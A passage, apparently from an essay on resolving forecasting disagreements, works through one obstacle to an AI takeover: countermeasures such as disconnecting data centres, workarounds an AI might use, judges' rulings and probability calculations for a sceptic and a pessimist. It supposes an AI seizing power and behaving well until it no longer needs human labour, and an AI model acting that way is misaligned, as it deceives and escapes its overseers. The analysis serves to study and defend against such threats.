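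| Rely on the fact that homes and hospitals use the same electricity | Prepare to disconnect data centres separately | Could people do this quickly, and in every country that matters? |
| Wait until machines can do the work | Keep track of how many workers AI still needs, and limit its authority before the number gets too low | Would competing companies and countries accept the cost? |

The specification rules out the last workaround for now, because the AI has only ten years and needs workers throughout. The judges set it aside for the second run. Assessing the other three takes different kinds of expertise. An electrical engineer could say whether an operator can disconnect a data centre without cutting off a hospital. A historian could look at how often workers in occupied countries kept essential services going, and why. A specialist in company law could say who would have to approve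 a large transfer of authority.

The judges might accept the first workaround only in part. Ordinary pay would keep people working while they noticed nothing unusual, but it might not be enough after the AI had openly seized power. The judges might accept that the plan to disconnect data centres would work at a single site, but doubt that several governments could carry it out at once. Rulings like these are more useful than "plausible" or "implausible" because each side knows what it would have to show to change the ruling.

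The group can now return to the probabilities. For simplicity, suppose the obstacle holds if people recognise the attempt in time, which has probability r, and then act together effectively, which has probability c if they have recognised it. The probability that the AI gets past the obstacle is

1 − rc.

Suppose the sceptic first puts this at 5%. After reading the judges' comments, the sceptic sets both r and c at 0.9, which gives 19%. The pessimist starts at 95%, then sets r at 0.4 and c at 0.3, which gives 88%. These numbers are invented. They apply to one obstacle and assume that the AI makes an attempt, so neither person has estimated the probability of a takeover. As a check on the wording, each should also be asked how likely the obstacle is to hold. The answers should be 81% and 12%.

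The two people are still 69 percentage points apart, but they can now see why. The sceptic's result would rise from 19% to 64% with the pessimist's figure for recognising the attempt, or to 73% with the pessimist's figure for acting together. Evidence about either assumption would be useful, but whether people could act together makes slightly more difference.

A possible crux is whether, within two years, at least three governments will practise disconnecting a large data centre while keeping nearby homes supplied. Suppose the pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, and would then lower the 88% to 70%. If they don't, the probability must rise to the value x that satisfies

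0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × x = 88%,

which is 92.5%. If the pessimist would not raise it in that case, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the governments will hold the drills, and would then go from 19% to 15%. If they don't, the same calculation says that the sceptic should go up to 25%.

The gap will shrink from 69 points to 55 if the drills take place and to 67.5 if they do not. The expected reduction from this question is 4 points using the pessimist's probabilities and 9 using the sceptic's. Four points is about 6% of the gap, close to what the Forecasting Research Institute expected from one of its top cruxes. The group will need several such questions, and at least one should be about whether people would recognise a takeover attempt in time.

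Finally, the group drops the assumption that the AI needs workers for the whole ten years. If machines could take over the work after five, the AI could behave well until then, and withdrawing labour afterwards would have no effect. The countermeasures that still matter are the ones people would have to carry out while the AI needed their labour, before it had given them any obvious reason to act.
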